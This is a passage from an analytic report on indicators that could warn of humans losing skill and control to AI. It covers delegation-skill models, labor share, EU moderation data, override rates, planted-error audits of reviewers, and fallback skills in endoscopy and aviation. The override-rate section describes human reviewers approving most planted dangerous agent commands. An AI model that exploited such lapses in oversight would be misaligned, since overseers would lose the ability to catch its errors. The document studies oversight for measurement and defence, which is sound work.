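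It is also unclear how to measure K. The researchers divide an AI model's score by an expert's on four tests and cap each ratio at 1. The average was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If these averages are taken as K, delegation's recovery rate would have fallen from 0.07 to 0.02 per step in two years. But the researchers regard the ratios as upper bounds, since a model that passes a medical licensing exam cannot necessarily do a doctor's job. They also describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, and the same is true of the slowing.

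### A model in which skill always looks slow

A second model reaches a similar result by a different route. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study a learner with skill θ who delegates a fraction p of tasks to an AI with skill θₐ:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here Δ is the strength of forgetting and κ is how fast habits of delegation adapt. The learner delegates more whenever the AI's loss, its squared distance from perfect performance, is smaller than the learner's own. As in the first model, there are two stable states: full skill without delegation, and no skill with full delegation. The saddle point between them is at θ = θₐ. The researchers use κ = 3 and Δ = 2 as defaults and do not claim to have calibrated them.

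Near full skill, a small amount of delegation decays at the rate κ(1 − θₐ)². (The published proof assigns this rate to the wrong stable state, but its general formula gives the value used here.) With κ = 3, the rate is 0.75 when the AI's skill is 0.5, 0.19 when it is 0.75 and 0.03 when it is 0.9. The rate therefore falls 25-fold over this range, while the AI's distance from perfection shrinks only fivefold. If the loss is squared, the warning comes even earlier.

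Skill has no such rate. If h is again the missing skill, then near the autonomous state

dh/dt ≈ −h² + Δ·p·h

Without delegation, the missing skill shrinks at a rate proportional to its square. From h = 0.1, the learner needs about 10 units of time to halve the gap, then about 20 to halve it again, then about 40. Progress slows because the learner improves by correcting errors, and under a squared loss small errors lead to almost no correction. This slowdown happens whether the AI is good or bad. Skill therefore always looks close to a tipping point, and we can't learn anything about the AI from its slowness.

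Delegation appears in the skill equation only as a term multiplied by h. A learner at exactly full skill who delegates a little loses no skill at first, so skill has a loading of 0 on the slow direction, compared with −0.6 in the simulations of the first model.

Huang and Vishnoi use a squared loss but also examine other powers. If the loss is the distance from perfection, skill recovers at a constant rate, and delegation's rate is κ(1 − θₐ), which falls fivefold rather than 25-fold. The permanent slowness of skill therefore depends on the squared loss, but the slowing of delegation and skill's loading of 0 do not.

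### Over the pass while recovery is still fast

Even if delegation share is the right variable to watch, either system can tip before its recovery from small disturbances slows much. The recovery rate measures how strongly a population is pulled back when it is close to equilibrium. It is a poor guide to how far the population is from the threshold beyond which it would not return, or to what might push it past that threshold.

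Peer pressure, for example, moves the pass without changing either rate of recovery from a very small shock. Its δ term in the first model is proportional to D², so it vanishes from the equations for small disturbances. At K = 0.85, raising δ from 0.5 to 2 moves the pass from 9 percent delegation to about 3 percent.

A single large increase in delegation can also tip the population into the dependent state. With δ back at 0.5 and K at 0.85, a fully skilled population that suddenly delegates 11 percent of its tasks eventually takes them back. If it delegates 13 percent, its skill falls just far enough for delegation to start growing again, and it ends up dependent. A small disturbance of delegation at this K still shrinks to 37 percent of its initial size in about 13 steps. At K = 0.5, the population would have to delegate more than about 42 percent of its tasks at once to become dependent.

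In other cases the population stays where it is and the ridge moves. Huang and Vishnoi prove that as the AI's skill rises, less delegation is enough to put a learner of a given skill on the dependent side. When the AI's skill is 0.5, a learner with 70 percent skill who delegates 20 percent of tasks is heading for full skill, because the ridge at that learner's skill level lies above 33 percent delegation. When the AI's skill is 0.7, the ridge lies at about 18 percent, and the same learner is heading for dependence. Delegation's recovery rate near full skill has fallen only from 0.75 to 0.27, but that rate describes people who have already settled in the autonomous state, and this learner was still on the way there. With AI improving every few months, many populations may be in this position.

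Huang and Vishnoi simulated learners with moderate random noise in how they judge the AI. The chance of ending with full skill still changed sharply near the boundary given by the noise-free equations. Noise of that size mattered little for learners well away from the boundary, but chance could decide the outcome for those close to it.

A temporary advantage for AI can have a permanent effect, too. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) simulated 10,000 people who occasionally reconsider whether to use AI, mostly by imitating others who do better. AI-assisted work was worth 0.6, compared with 1 for an expert working alone, and few people used AI. He then temporarily doubled the value of AI-assisted work, as a period of very low prices might. If the boost lasted less than about 16 times the average interval between reconsiderations (about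 four months for people who reconsider once a week), most people returned to working alone. If it lasted longer, the population stayed with AI. There would have been no slowing down before the boost, because the underlying conditions were constant until it began.

### How far the order depends on the assumptions

Both of the two-variable models above have a stable state with exactly zero delegation, which few workplaces now resemble. Because delegation is exactly zero in that state, a loss of skill cannot change D.

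In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) let people switch spontaneously between working alone and using AI, so there are always some people using AI. As the benefit of AI rises, the low-adoption state disappears in a fold at a benefit of about 0.925 (where 1 is the value of fully skilled work). By then about 5 percent of people use AI.

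Their equations for adoption and average skill imply that, along the slow direction, skill falls by 1 − η for each unit rise in adoption, where η is the lowest level skill can reach. In their main example η is 0, so skill changes as much as adoption along this direction, and both slow down close to the fold.

Adoption still gives the earlier warning. With equally strong shocks to both variables, the linearized equations imply that the variance of adoption rises about 5.5-fold as the benefit of AI goes from 0.6 to 0.9, while the variance of skill rises by about half. Skill always recovers slowly, so its variance is already large, which makes the new fluctuations hard to detect. The irrelevant variable had a similar effect in the measurement that was only partly aligned with the slow direction.

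Lambiotte's model shows the same order. If people choose only by imitation, a small AI share falls back toward zero at a rate proportional to 1 − b, where b is the value of AI-assisted work, while skill's recovery rate stays the same. With his standard parameters, AI use becomes the slower variable once b exceeds 0.75. But if 2 percent of decisions are random, the low-adoption state already disappears at b ≈ 0.82. An analyst who extrapolated the falling recovery rate from low values of b to zero would wrongly expect the tipping point at b = 1.

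Frigerio and colleagues also show that the tipping point depends on how quickly skills adapt compared with how often people switch. When skills adapt relatively quickly, those who work alone stay highly skilled even if many others use AI, which weakens the loop. In their simulations with individual workers, as skills adapted faster, the range of benefits with two stable states narrowed and eventually disappeared. There would then be no tipping point that changes in delegation share could help predict.

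All four models assume that the quality or benefit of the AI changes slowly and directly affects only the decision to delegate. This assumption matters most because it is why delegation slows first. If AI improves while training and working habits stay the same, the models are a reason to watch delegation share before skill. But an employer could also leave the AI alone and cut training. In the first model, with K at 0.5, lowering the learning rate α from 0.05 to 0.01 moves the pass from 28 percent delegation to about 12 percent. Delegation still recovers from small disturbances as fast as before, but the recovery rate of skill falls to a fifth of what it was, and someone watching only the delegation share would miss that slowdown.

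## Would labor's share of income or AI's share of decisions carry the signal?

The models of delegation and skill contain no wages, so they give no loading for labor share. Labor share is appealing because it has a long record. The US series has a value for every quarter since the start of 1947, or 319 values by the third quarter of 2026, while the European Union's database of content moderation decisions, which shows how many decisions platforms automate, began only in September 2023. But a long record is one of five requirements, and labor share does badly on most of the others.

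### How the US government computes labor share

Government statisticians compute labor share by dividing the pay and benefits of everyone who works in a sector by the value of what the sector produces. The main US series covers businesses outside farming, about three quarters of the economy. Employees' pay is fairly easy to measure because employers report it to the government. Self-employed people's pay is harder to measure because a shopkeeper's income, for example, is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her shop, and nobody records the split. Statisticians therefore assume that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees do, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* explains.

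Suppose employees work 90 hours at $30 an hour, self-employed people work 10 hours, and the output is worth $5,500. The bureau counts $2,700 for the employees and $300 for the self-employed, because it assumes the self-employed also make $30 an hour, whatever they really earned. Labor share is then 3,000/5,500, or 54.5 percent. The hours of the self-employed come from a household survey. If the survey put them at 11 instead of 10, labor share would rise by about half a point even if nobody's pay changed.

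In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this assumption produced the impossible result that the self-employed earned more from labor than they earned in total. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, whose work the Bureau of Labor Statistics summarizes, attributed about a third of the decline in labor share to the same assumption.

Labor's share of income peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell slowly until about 2000 and faster afterwards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported a record low of 52.8 percent for the second quarter in its September edition and a new low of 52.7 percent for the third quarter in its December edition.

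Revisions can be as large as the movements an analyst would want to study. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a record low labor share of 53.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025. In May Indeed Hiring Lab reported 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026, also a record low, so the bureau must have raised the earlier figure by then. The bureau later cut the first-quarter figure to 53.7 percent. In January it had revised second-quarter 2025 growth in labor costs per unit of output from +1.0 to −2.9 percent at an annual rate. If prices stayed as first estimated, that change alone lowers the quarter's labor share by about half a point.

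The January release also revised some compensation figures as far back as 2018. An older account from the bureau put labor share at 58.4 percent in late 2016, while the current index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies about 56 percent for 2017, so later revisions probably lowered the figures for that whole period.

Labor's share of income has a problem meeting the requirement of steady noise. Data on benefits typically arrive once a year, and statisticians extend them through the current quarters until new data come in. The latest quarters therefore contain more estimation than older ones, so a change in variance or autocorrelation at the end of the series may come from how statisticians built it.

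Economists also disagree about the denominator. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a different official measure, employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income, which may end 2026 below half for the first time since 1929. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income*, object that gross income includes depreciation and taxes, which nobody receives as income from capital. With both excluded, employees received 68.3 percent of income in the second quarter of 2026, close to the 69 percent of the late 1940s and below the 75 percent of the 1970s. They also note that every dollar of tariff revenue raises the "nonlabor" share, so trade policy can change labor's share even when pay stays the same.

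### Why it has fallen

Most proposed causes of the decline in labor's share have little to do with modern AI. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary, Karabarbounis and Neiman examined more than 50 countries and concluded that cheaper investment goods, particularly computers, led firms to use more capital and less labor. They attributed about half of the decline to this. Elsby and colleagues pointed to inputs that firms buy from countries with cheaper labor. Lawrence argued that technical change had in effect increased the supply of labor and so reduced labor's share.

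Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the latest fall in labor's share of income. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom and come from a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring after the pandemic and capital spending (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Scheid (2026) attributes at least part of the fall to AI adoption. Labor's share was already declining before the AI boom, first dipping below 60 percent in 2005. This supports Daco's view but does not rule out a contribution from AI in the past three years.

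AI may now be one cause of changes in labor's share of income, but tariffs, oil prices and workers' bargaining power would keep moving it even if nobody delegated anything to AI. Those fluctuations would delay the warning, as the irrelevant variable did in the partly aligned measurement.

A single jump in the data can also cause a false alarm. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, a JPMorgan economist who compared labor share with other measures, such as the return on capital, and found a shift in level between the years before and after the pandemic. A jump like this raises both the variance and the autocorrelation of a series unless the analyst removes it, whether or not a tipping point is near.

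### Quarterly figures and monthly recoveries

Warning signals depend on short-term fluctuations in human control, and labor's share of income probably has a loading near 0 on those. If a hospital lets AI admit patients during a bad flu season, human control falls and then recovers, but the doctors' salaries stay the same. Over ten years, the hospital might employ fewer doctors as it delegates more to AI, and labor share would then fall.

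Even with a good loading, quarterly figures would be too sparse if recovery took only weeks. Suppose a disturbance shrinks to 37 percent of its size in one month. Readings taken three months apart then have an autocorrelation of exp(−3), or 0.05. Labor share is a ratio of totals for the whole quarter, though, and such totals behave like averages. Averaging makes neighboring quarters more alike, because a disturbance late in one quarter carries over into the next. In the simple model the effect is as follows:

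| Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% | Autocorrelation, one reading per quarter | Autocorrelation, quarterly averages |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 month | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 2 months | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 10 months | 0.74 | 0.82 |

With ten years of quarterly data, an estimate of autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.15. A slowdown from one month to two would raise the autocorrelation by 0.17 to 0.20, an increase that is hard to distinguish from chance. The variance would rise too, but that alone is weak evidence.

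Quarterly figures are frequent enough if recovery takes a year or more, but too few of them cover the period since chatbots began to spread. Only 15 of the 319 quarters fall after the end of 2022. With a recovery time of one year, the variance estimated from those 15 quarters would have a relative error of about 73 percent. The earlier quarters can show how labor share normally fluctuates, but little about how it responds to delegation.

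### Pay and influence can part ways

Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* treats wage share as a stand-in for influence, as Kulveit and colleagues do, and discusses scenarios by the economists Korinek and Suh. In one, people keep much of their wage share because there are always more complex tasks that machines cannot yet do. In another, task complexity has an upper limit, and wages collapse once automation passes it.

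In this second scenario, labor share collapses because machines leave no tasks for people. As Nottingham describes it, this can happen without any stable state losing its stability. Labor share could therefore collapse dramatically without any slowing beforehand.

Korinek and Suh also consider a society that reserves some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible. But judges could earn good salaries for signing rulings that an AI system wrote, and labor's share would then stay high while their influence disappeared.

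The distribution of pay can also hide a loss of influence. The accounting firm from the earlier example pays $550,000 of its $1 million to its staff. Suppose it replaces ten accountants on $45,000 each with an AI system and adds the $450,000 saved to the salary of the manager who runs the system. If the system costs almost nothing, labor share stays at 55 percent, although ten people have lost their say in how the firm does its work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that labor share cannot show inequality between workers, since it counts a chief executive's pay together with everyone else's.

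Labor share can also fall while people keep their influence. Citizens might tax the profits of automated companies heavily and vote on how to spend the money. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a government funded this way no longer needs its citizens' work and may stop listening to them. That may be true, but it would depend on the strength of the country's institutions, which labor share does not measure.

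### A public record of automated decisions

Delegation share is a more promising candidate in the models, and some real data on it exist. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons whenever they restrict a user's content or account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that the statement must also disclose whether the platform used automated means. Platforms send copies of these statements to a public database.

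The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, with 43 percent of the decisions fully automated. Platforms file almost in real time, so researchers can build a daily series, frequent enough to follow recoveries that take weeks. The sample record in the European Commission's *API and Schema* has separate fields for automated detection and automated decision, and the second allows the answer "partially". Software may find a post and leave a person to decide whether to remove it, so automated detection does not always mean an automated decision.

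The database covers only decisions to restrict something. If software examines a million posts and leaves them all online, none of those decisions appear. "Automated" can also mean a simple rule that platforms used long before modern AI. Maynard points out in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that the figures are self-reported and unaudited. Maynard adds that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost entirely about product listings, so nearly any total across platforms mostly measures Google Shopping.

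AI companies can measure delegation using their own usage data. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models into automation, where people hand over a task, and augmentation, where they work on it with the model. Because the index omits work that people never bring to Claude, it doesn't measure what fraction of all work they delegate. A new feature could also change the mix of automation and augmentation within weeks by attracting different users.

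### A drop in spam can look like a return to human control

Even within a single platform, the automated share can change because the content changes. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, compared four periodic reports that Instagram published under the same law. The first did not list spam separately. From their counts for the other three, one can work out the automated share with and without spam, which software removes almost without human help:

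| Instagram report | Removals | Automated, all content | Spam as a share of removals | Automated, without spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 37.0 million | 96% | 80% | 82% |
| Third | 12.1 million | 87% | 43% | 79% |
| Fourth | 6.8 million | 86% | 48% | 73% |

Instagram's automated share fell by almost 10 points between the second and third reports, but about two thirds of that fall came from a decline in spam, not from Instagram returning work to human moderators. If software had kept handling the same fraction of spam and the same fraction of everything else, the overall share would still have dropped to 90 percent.

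Between the third and fourth reports, by contrast, the overall share hardly moved, while the automated share of other removals fell by 6 points. Part of that may be because Instagram merged some categories and added others in the fourth report. Sekwenz and colleagues also found that the listed categories do not add up to the totals, and that Instagram's reports do not match its entries in the EU database.

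Changes in content can also look like slowing down. If a wave of spam lasts three months, the automated share stays high until the wave ends and then falls back. An analyst might mistake the length of the spam wave for a slow recovery of human control. Tracking one type of content on one platform reduces this problem, and Maynard recommends something similar for other reasons.

### What a count of decisions leaves out

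In the EU database, removing a duplicate listing for a handbag counts as much as removing a politician's post the day before an election. Suppose an organization makes 1,000 decisions a month, of which 995 are routine and the other 5 together matter as much as all the routine ones. If it hands the routine decisions to AI, its delegation share is 99.5 percent by number but 50 percent by importance. If it then hands over the last five, the share by number rises by only half a percentage point, although the organization has given up the other half of its control. Fluctuations in the share by number would carry almost no information about those five decisions.

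Weighting decisions by importance would help, but somebody has to choose the weights. A bank could weight its loan decisions by the loan amount, but there is no obvious unit for comparing a removed post with a closed account.

The count also does not show who sets the options. A moderator may decide every case she sees, and all of those decisions count as human, even though software selected the cases from millions of posts. Platform managers write the rules that an automated system applies. They could reverse a million future decisions by changing one rule, and that power does not appear in the automated share either. In a society, who can still change such rules may matter more than how many decisions people make.

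### Measuring recovery in the existing records

Recessions repeatedly disturb labor's share of income, which provides something like a repeated experiment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that, in six recessions up to 2009, labor share fell by an average of 1.3 points in the three quarters after the recession ended, then stayed about level for another five. The pattern after the 2007–2009 recession resembled the earlier ones. The bureau did not design this comparison to test for slowing down, but it gives no sign that the response had changed by then. Labor share also returns only weakly to its old level after a disturbance, for reasons such as high unemployment and employers' reluctance to raise wages. In the simple model, this persistence would look like a sign that the system was close to tipping.

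The EU database would allow a more direct test. Sekwenz and colleagues used it to check whether Instagram's figures were consistent, but researchers could also use it to measure how quickly a disturbance dies away. They could choose one type of content on one platform and look for events that suddenly raised the automated share, such as a breaking news story that overwhelmed the moderators. They could then compare how long the share took to return to its earlier level after earlier and later events. They would also have to check that the platform had not changed its reporting rules or dismissed its moderators in the meantime.

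The database covered about 38 months by December 2026, which would limit the result. If disturbances lasted one month in the first half and two months in the second, the true variance would double. But the measured variance would have a relative error of about 32 percent in the first half and 46 percent in the second, so a measured doubling could easily be due to chance. If recovery took only three days at first, the same record would contain hundreds of recovery times and could show a halving of the recovery rate quite clearly. The database could therefore already show a slowdown in routines that recover within days, but detecting slower recovery from the loss of trained moderators, which takes months or years to repair, would require a much longer record.

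## Would override rates or fallback capacity carry the signal?

Unlike a count of automated decisions, override rates and fallback capacity give some indication of whether people still check the AI's work and whether they could do it themselves, but both are hard to use as warning signals. The override rate depends on how good the AI is as well as how carefully people review its work, and careful review affects it less as the AI improves. Fallback capacity can be measured only when people work without the AI, and a single test shows its level but not how fast it recovers.

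### One falling rate, two explanations

Benjamin Boudreaux, who helped build RAND's model of human agency, suggests in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) tracking how often people override AI recommendations. A trend in that rate is hard to interpret, because it depends on three quantities. Let e be the fraction of AI outputs that are wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches an error, and f the chance that a reviewer rejects a correct output. The override rate is then

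r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose an accounting firm's AI gets 10 percent of tax returns wrong. The accountants catch 80 percent of the errors and reject 1 percent of the correct returns, so they override 8.9 percent in total. The rate could fall below 3 percent in two very different ways:

| Situation | e | d | f | Override rate | Errors missed per 1,000 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 1% | 8.9% | 20 |
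| The AI improves | 2% | 80% | 1% | 2.6% | 4 |
| The reviewers get careless | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2.9% | 80 |

The override rate doesn't distinguish the last two cases, although clients receive 20 times as many faulty returns in one as in the other. Both changes can also happen together. If e falls to 2 percent and d to 20 percent, the accountants miss 16 errors per 1,000 returns, fewer than at the start. The clients are better off, but the accountants have almost stopped correcting the AI.

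The formula also shows why the override rate is a poor place to look for slowing down. When d changes by 10 points, r changes by e times as much, which is 1 point if e is 10 percent but only 0.2 points if e is 2 percent. The override rate's loading on reviewers' care is therefore e, the AI's error rate. Variance depends on the square of the loading, so if the AI makes a fifth as many errors, d contributes only 1/25 as much variance. Even if reviewers' care meanwhile recovered ten times more slowly, so that its own variance rose tenfold, its contribution to the variance of the override rate would still fall by 60 percent. Changes in f have a loading of almost 1, so swings in how fussy the reviewers are could easily hide what remains of the signal.

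### What real override rates contain

Hospitals have long experience with override rates, because their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. These warnings generally come from fixed rules, not modern AI, but doctors face the same choice of whether to accept them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46 to 96 percent. Experts judged 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A high rate can therefore mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that the software produces many bad ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out that false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so bad warnings can also lead doctors to ignore good ones.

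Checking individual overrides gives more information. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, of which providers accepted 40 percent. Researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 providers with the highest override rates and judged 68 percent appropriate.

Doctors also sometimes override an alert while intending to follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason they gave, for a third of the overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27 percent, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended.

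A steady overall override rate can also hide large differences between specialties. Doctors overrode between 34 and 40 percent of one type of painkiller alert in each year from 2020 to 2024, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. The rate was 4 percent in emergency medicine and 57 percent in rheumatology. As with spam on Instagram, a change in the mix of specialties could therefore change the overall rate without any doctor behaving differently.

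In content moderation, the closest equivalent is how often platforms reverse a decision on appeal, but there users choose which decisions a reviewer sees. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 50 of the removals, and the platform restores 10 posts, a reversal rate of 20 percent. If half of the users with good cases lose faith and stop appealing, the platform restores 5 posts out of 45. The rate drops to 11 percent, which would make the platform seem to be making fewer mistakes.

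For AI agents, the answer depends on what counts as an override. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions are not corrections, since in 17 percent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help.

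Among Anthropic staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff seem to have intervened less because the agent improved. But a Claude model judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded, and the figures do not include the fraction of mistakes that staff caught.

### Planting errors with known answers

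An organization can measure that fraction by slipping errors of its own into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If it also includes outputs it knows to be correct, it can measure f, and the AI's error rate follows from

e = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the accounting example, this gives 2 percent for the firm with the better AI and 10 percent for the firm with careless reviewers. With 100 planted errors, the estimate of d has a standard error of about 4 points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 80 percent from 20.

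Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. During a coding session, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

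In everyday use, people reject 3 percent of permission requests. If 1 percent of requests were dangerous and people caught 13.6 percent of those, these catches would account for only 0.14 of the 3 percentage points. Nearly all rejections would be of harmless commands, so the rejection rate would mostly follow f. People reject the agent's plans much more often, at a rate of 39 percent.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the automated check. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were not working on their own projects. The new default makes the rejection rate harder to track, because it changes which commands people see.

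Errors can get through for reasons other than carelessness. NEJM Clinician summarizes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose chatbot gave advice with planted errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those whose chatbot gave sound advice.

The result of such a test depends on which errors the testers plant. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29 percent of planted errors that were off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four. They also disputed 10 percent of the correct ratings. If the planted errors became harder to catch over the years, the reviewers would seem to be getting worse. But if the errors stayed the same, they might stop resembling those the AI makes.

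Airports have used a similar method for years. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags, and managers use the results to find officers who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain this method in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* and note that some of the pictures look unrealistic, which may make the test less useful.

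Planted errors can also make reviewers more careful. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10 percent of ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials that contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Later experiments suggested that this happened because the T seemed more common. To limit this effect, a firm should plant few errors. If 2 percent of its AI's outputs are wrong, one planted error per 100 outputs raises the error rate its reviewers see by half. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which also suggests that d will fall as AI improves.

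If a firm ran the test every week, it could also measure recovery. For example, if d dropped from 80 to 60 percent during each busy season, the firm could compare how many weeks d took to return to normal from year to year. Recovery time would be a much better warning signal than the override rate, though it would probably reflect attention more than skill.

### Why fallback capacity changes slowly

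Fallback capacity is a stock, like the water in a reservoir. Practice, training and hiring add to it, while forgetting and departures drain it. Most of the stock carries over from month to month, so brief changes in what adds to it or drains it have little effect. If 2 percent of a firm's experienced accountants leave each month, the firm loses 2 percent of them during a one-month hiring freeze, but about half during a three-year freeze. Skill recovers slowly in the models of delegation for the same reason, even when no tipping point is near.

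Normal operations would not reveal such a loss. A firm's ability to prepare returns without AI could drop from 90 to 60 percent while every return still goes out on time.

### Endoscopists on the days without AI

Direct evidence of such losses is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians lose skill after using AI. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025), looked at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find growths in the colon. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how 19 experienced endoscopists worked without it.

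In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it persisted when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

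The clinics also performed more colonoscopies, up from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland suspended its screening program and they used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths with or without AI. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, perhaps partly because they were returning to normal after an unusually good period.

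Another objection comes from Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, he doubts that endoscopists with 27 years of experience could lose real skill within three months and suggests they may only have changed their habits. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably takes over one of them. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

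Habits probably recover much faster than skills. If the endoscopists had merely stopped searching as carefully, a few days in a row without AI might restore their detection rate, but lost skill might take months to recover. Measuring the detection rate repeatedly during a longer break from AI could distinguish the two explanations, which a single measurement cannot do.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test by following 13 endoscopists in Norway before, during and after their use of AI. The endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7 percent of patients before, 31.5 percent during and 30.0 percent after. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. But they did not test the endoscopists without AI during the period of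 AI use, so nobody knows whether these doctors' unaided skill declined and then recovered. Some were also still learning, which could have masked a decline.

### Pilots without the flight computer

Aviation's longer history with automation shows that fallback capacity has several parts. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with various automated systems switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and steer well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the navigation computer, 7 of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon a landing, and 6 then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. When the researchers secretly made an altimeter faulty, 12 pilots strayed from their assigned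 altitude.

Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they had worked with automation, so the study cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost. But all 16 said they had trained extensively with the older navigation equipment, and none still practiced with it.

The finding that steering skills survive is also disputed. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected pilots flew a landing approach by hand, and long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so automation may not be the main cause of the difference. A drill that tested only steering could still miss a serious loss of navigation skill.

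### From a level to a recovery rate

All these studies measured the level of fallback capacity or compared it between groups, but a warning signal would come from how quickly that level recovers. The level can be low but stable and quick to recover, or high but slower to recover each year.

Regular exercises without AI could turn one kind of measurement into the other. Suppose an accounting firm's staff can normally do 80 percent of the AI's work in such an exercise. After a busy season in which the AI did nearly everything, they manage only 60 percent. The firm repeats the exercise every month, and does the same after another busy season two years later:

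| Months after the busy season | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 68% | 64% |
| 2 | 73% | 67% |
| 3 | 76% | 70% |

The level starts at 60 percent both times, but the gap to the normal level shrinks by 40 percent a month in the first year and by only 20 percent a month two years later. This drop in the recovery rate, from 0.51 to 0.22 per month, is what "slowing down" refers to.

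The firm needs to run several exercises before most of the gap has closed. If a disturbance takes two months to shrink to 37 percent, as in the first year, monthly exercises are barely frequent enough, but if it takes a year, one every three months would do. Annual exams would miss much of the change. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment in which pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying.

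Each exercise also has to be large. If the staff prepare 50 old returns by hand, the result has a standard error of about 7 points, which is more than the difference between the two columns in any month. With 400 returns, the error falls to a little over 2 points, but at two hours per return, that takes 800 hours a month, or about five full-time accountants.

In medicine, the signal would be harder to detect because the effects are smaller. Suppose endoscopists' detection rate drops by 6 percentage points, as it did in Poland, and then recovers. After two months, 2.2 points of the drop would remain if the recovery time were two months, and 3.6 points if it were four. To make that difference twice its standard error, researchers would need about 3,700 colonoscopies performed without AI, which would have taken the four Polish clinics 17 months.

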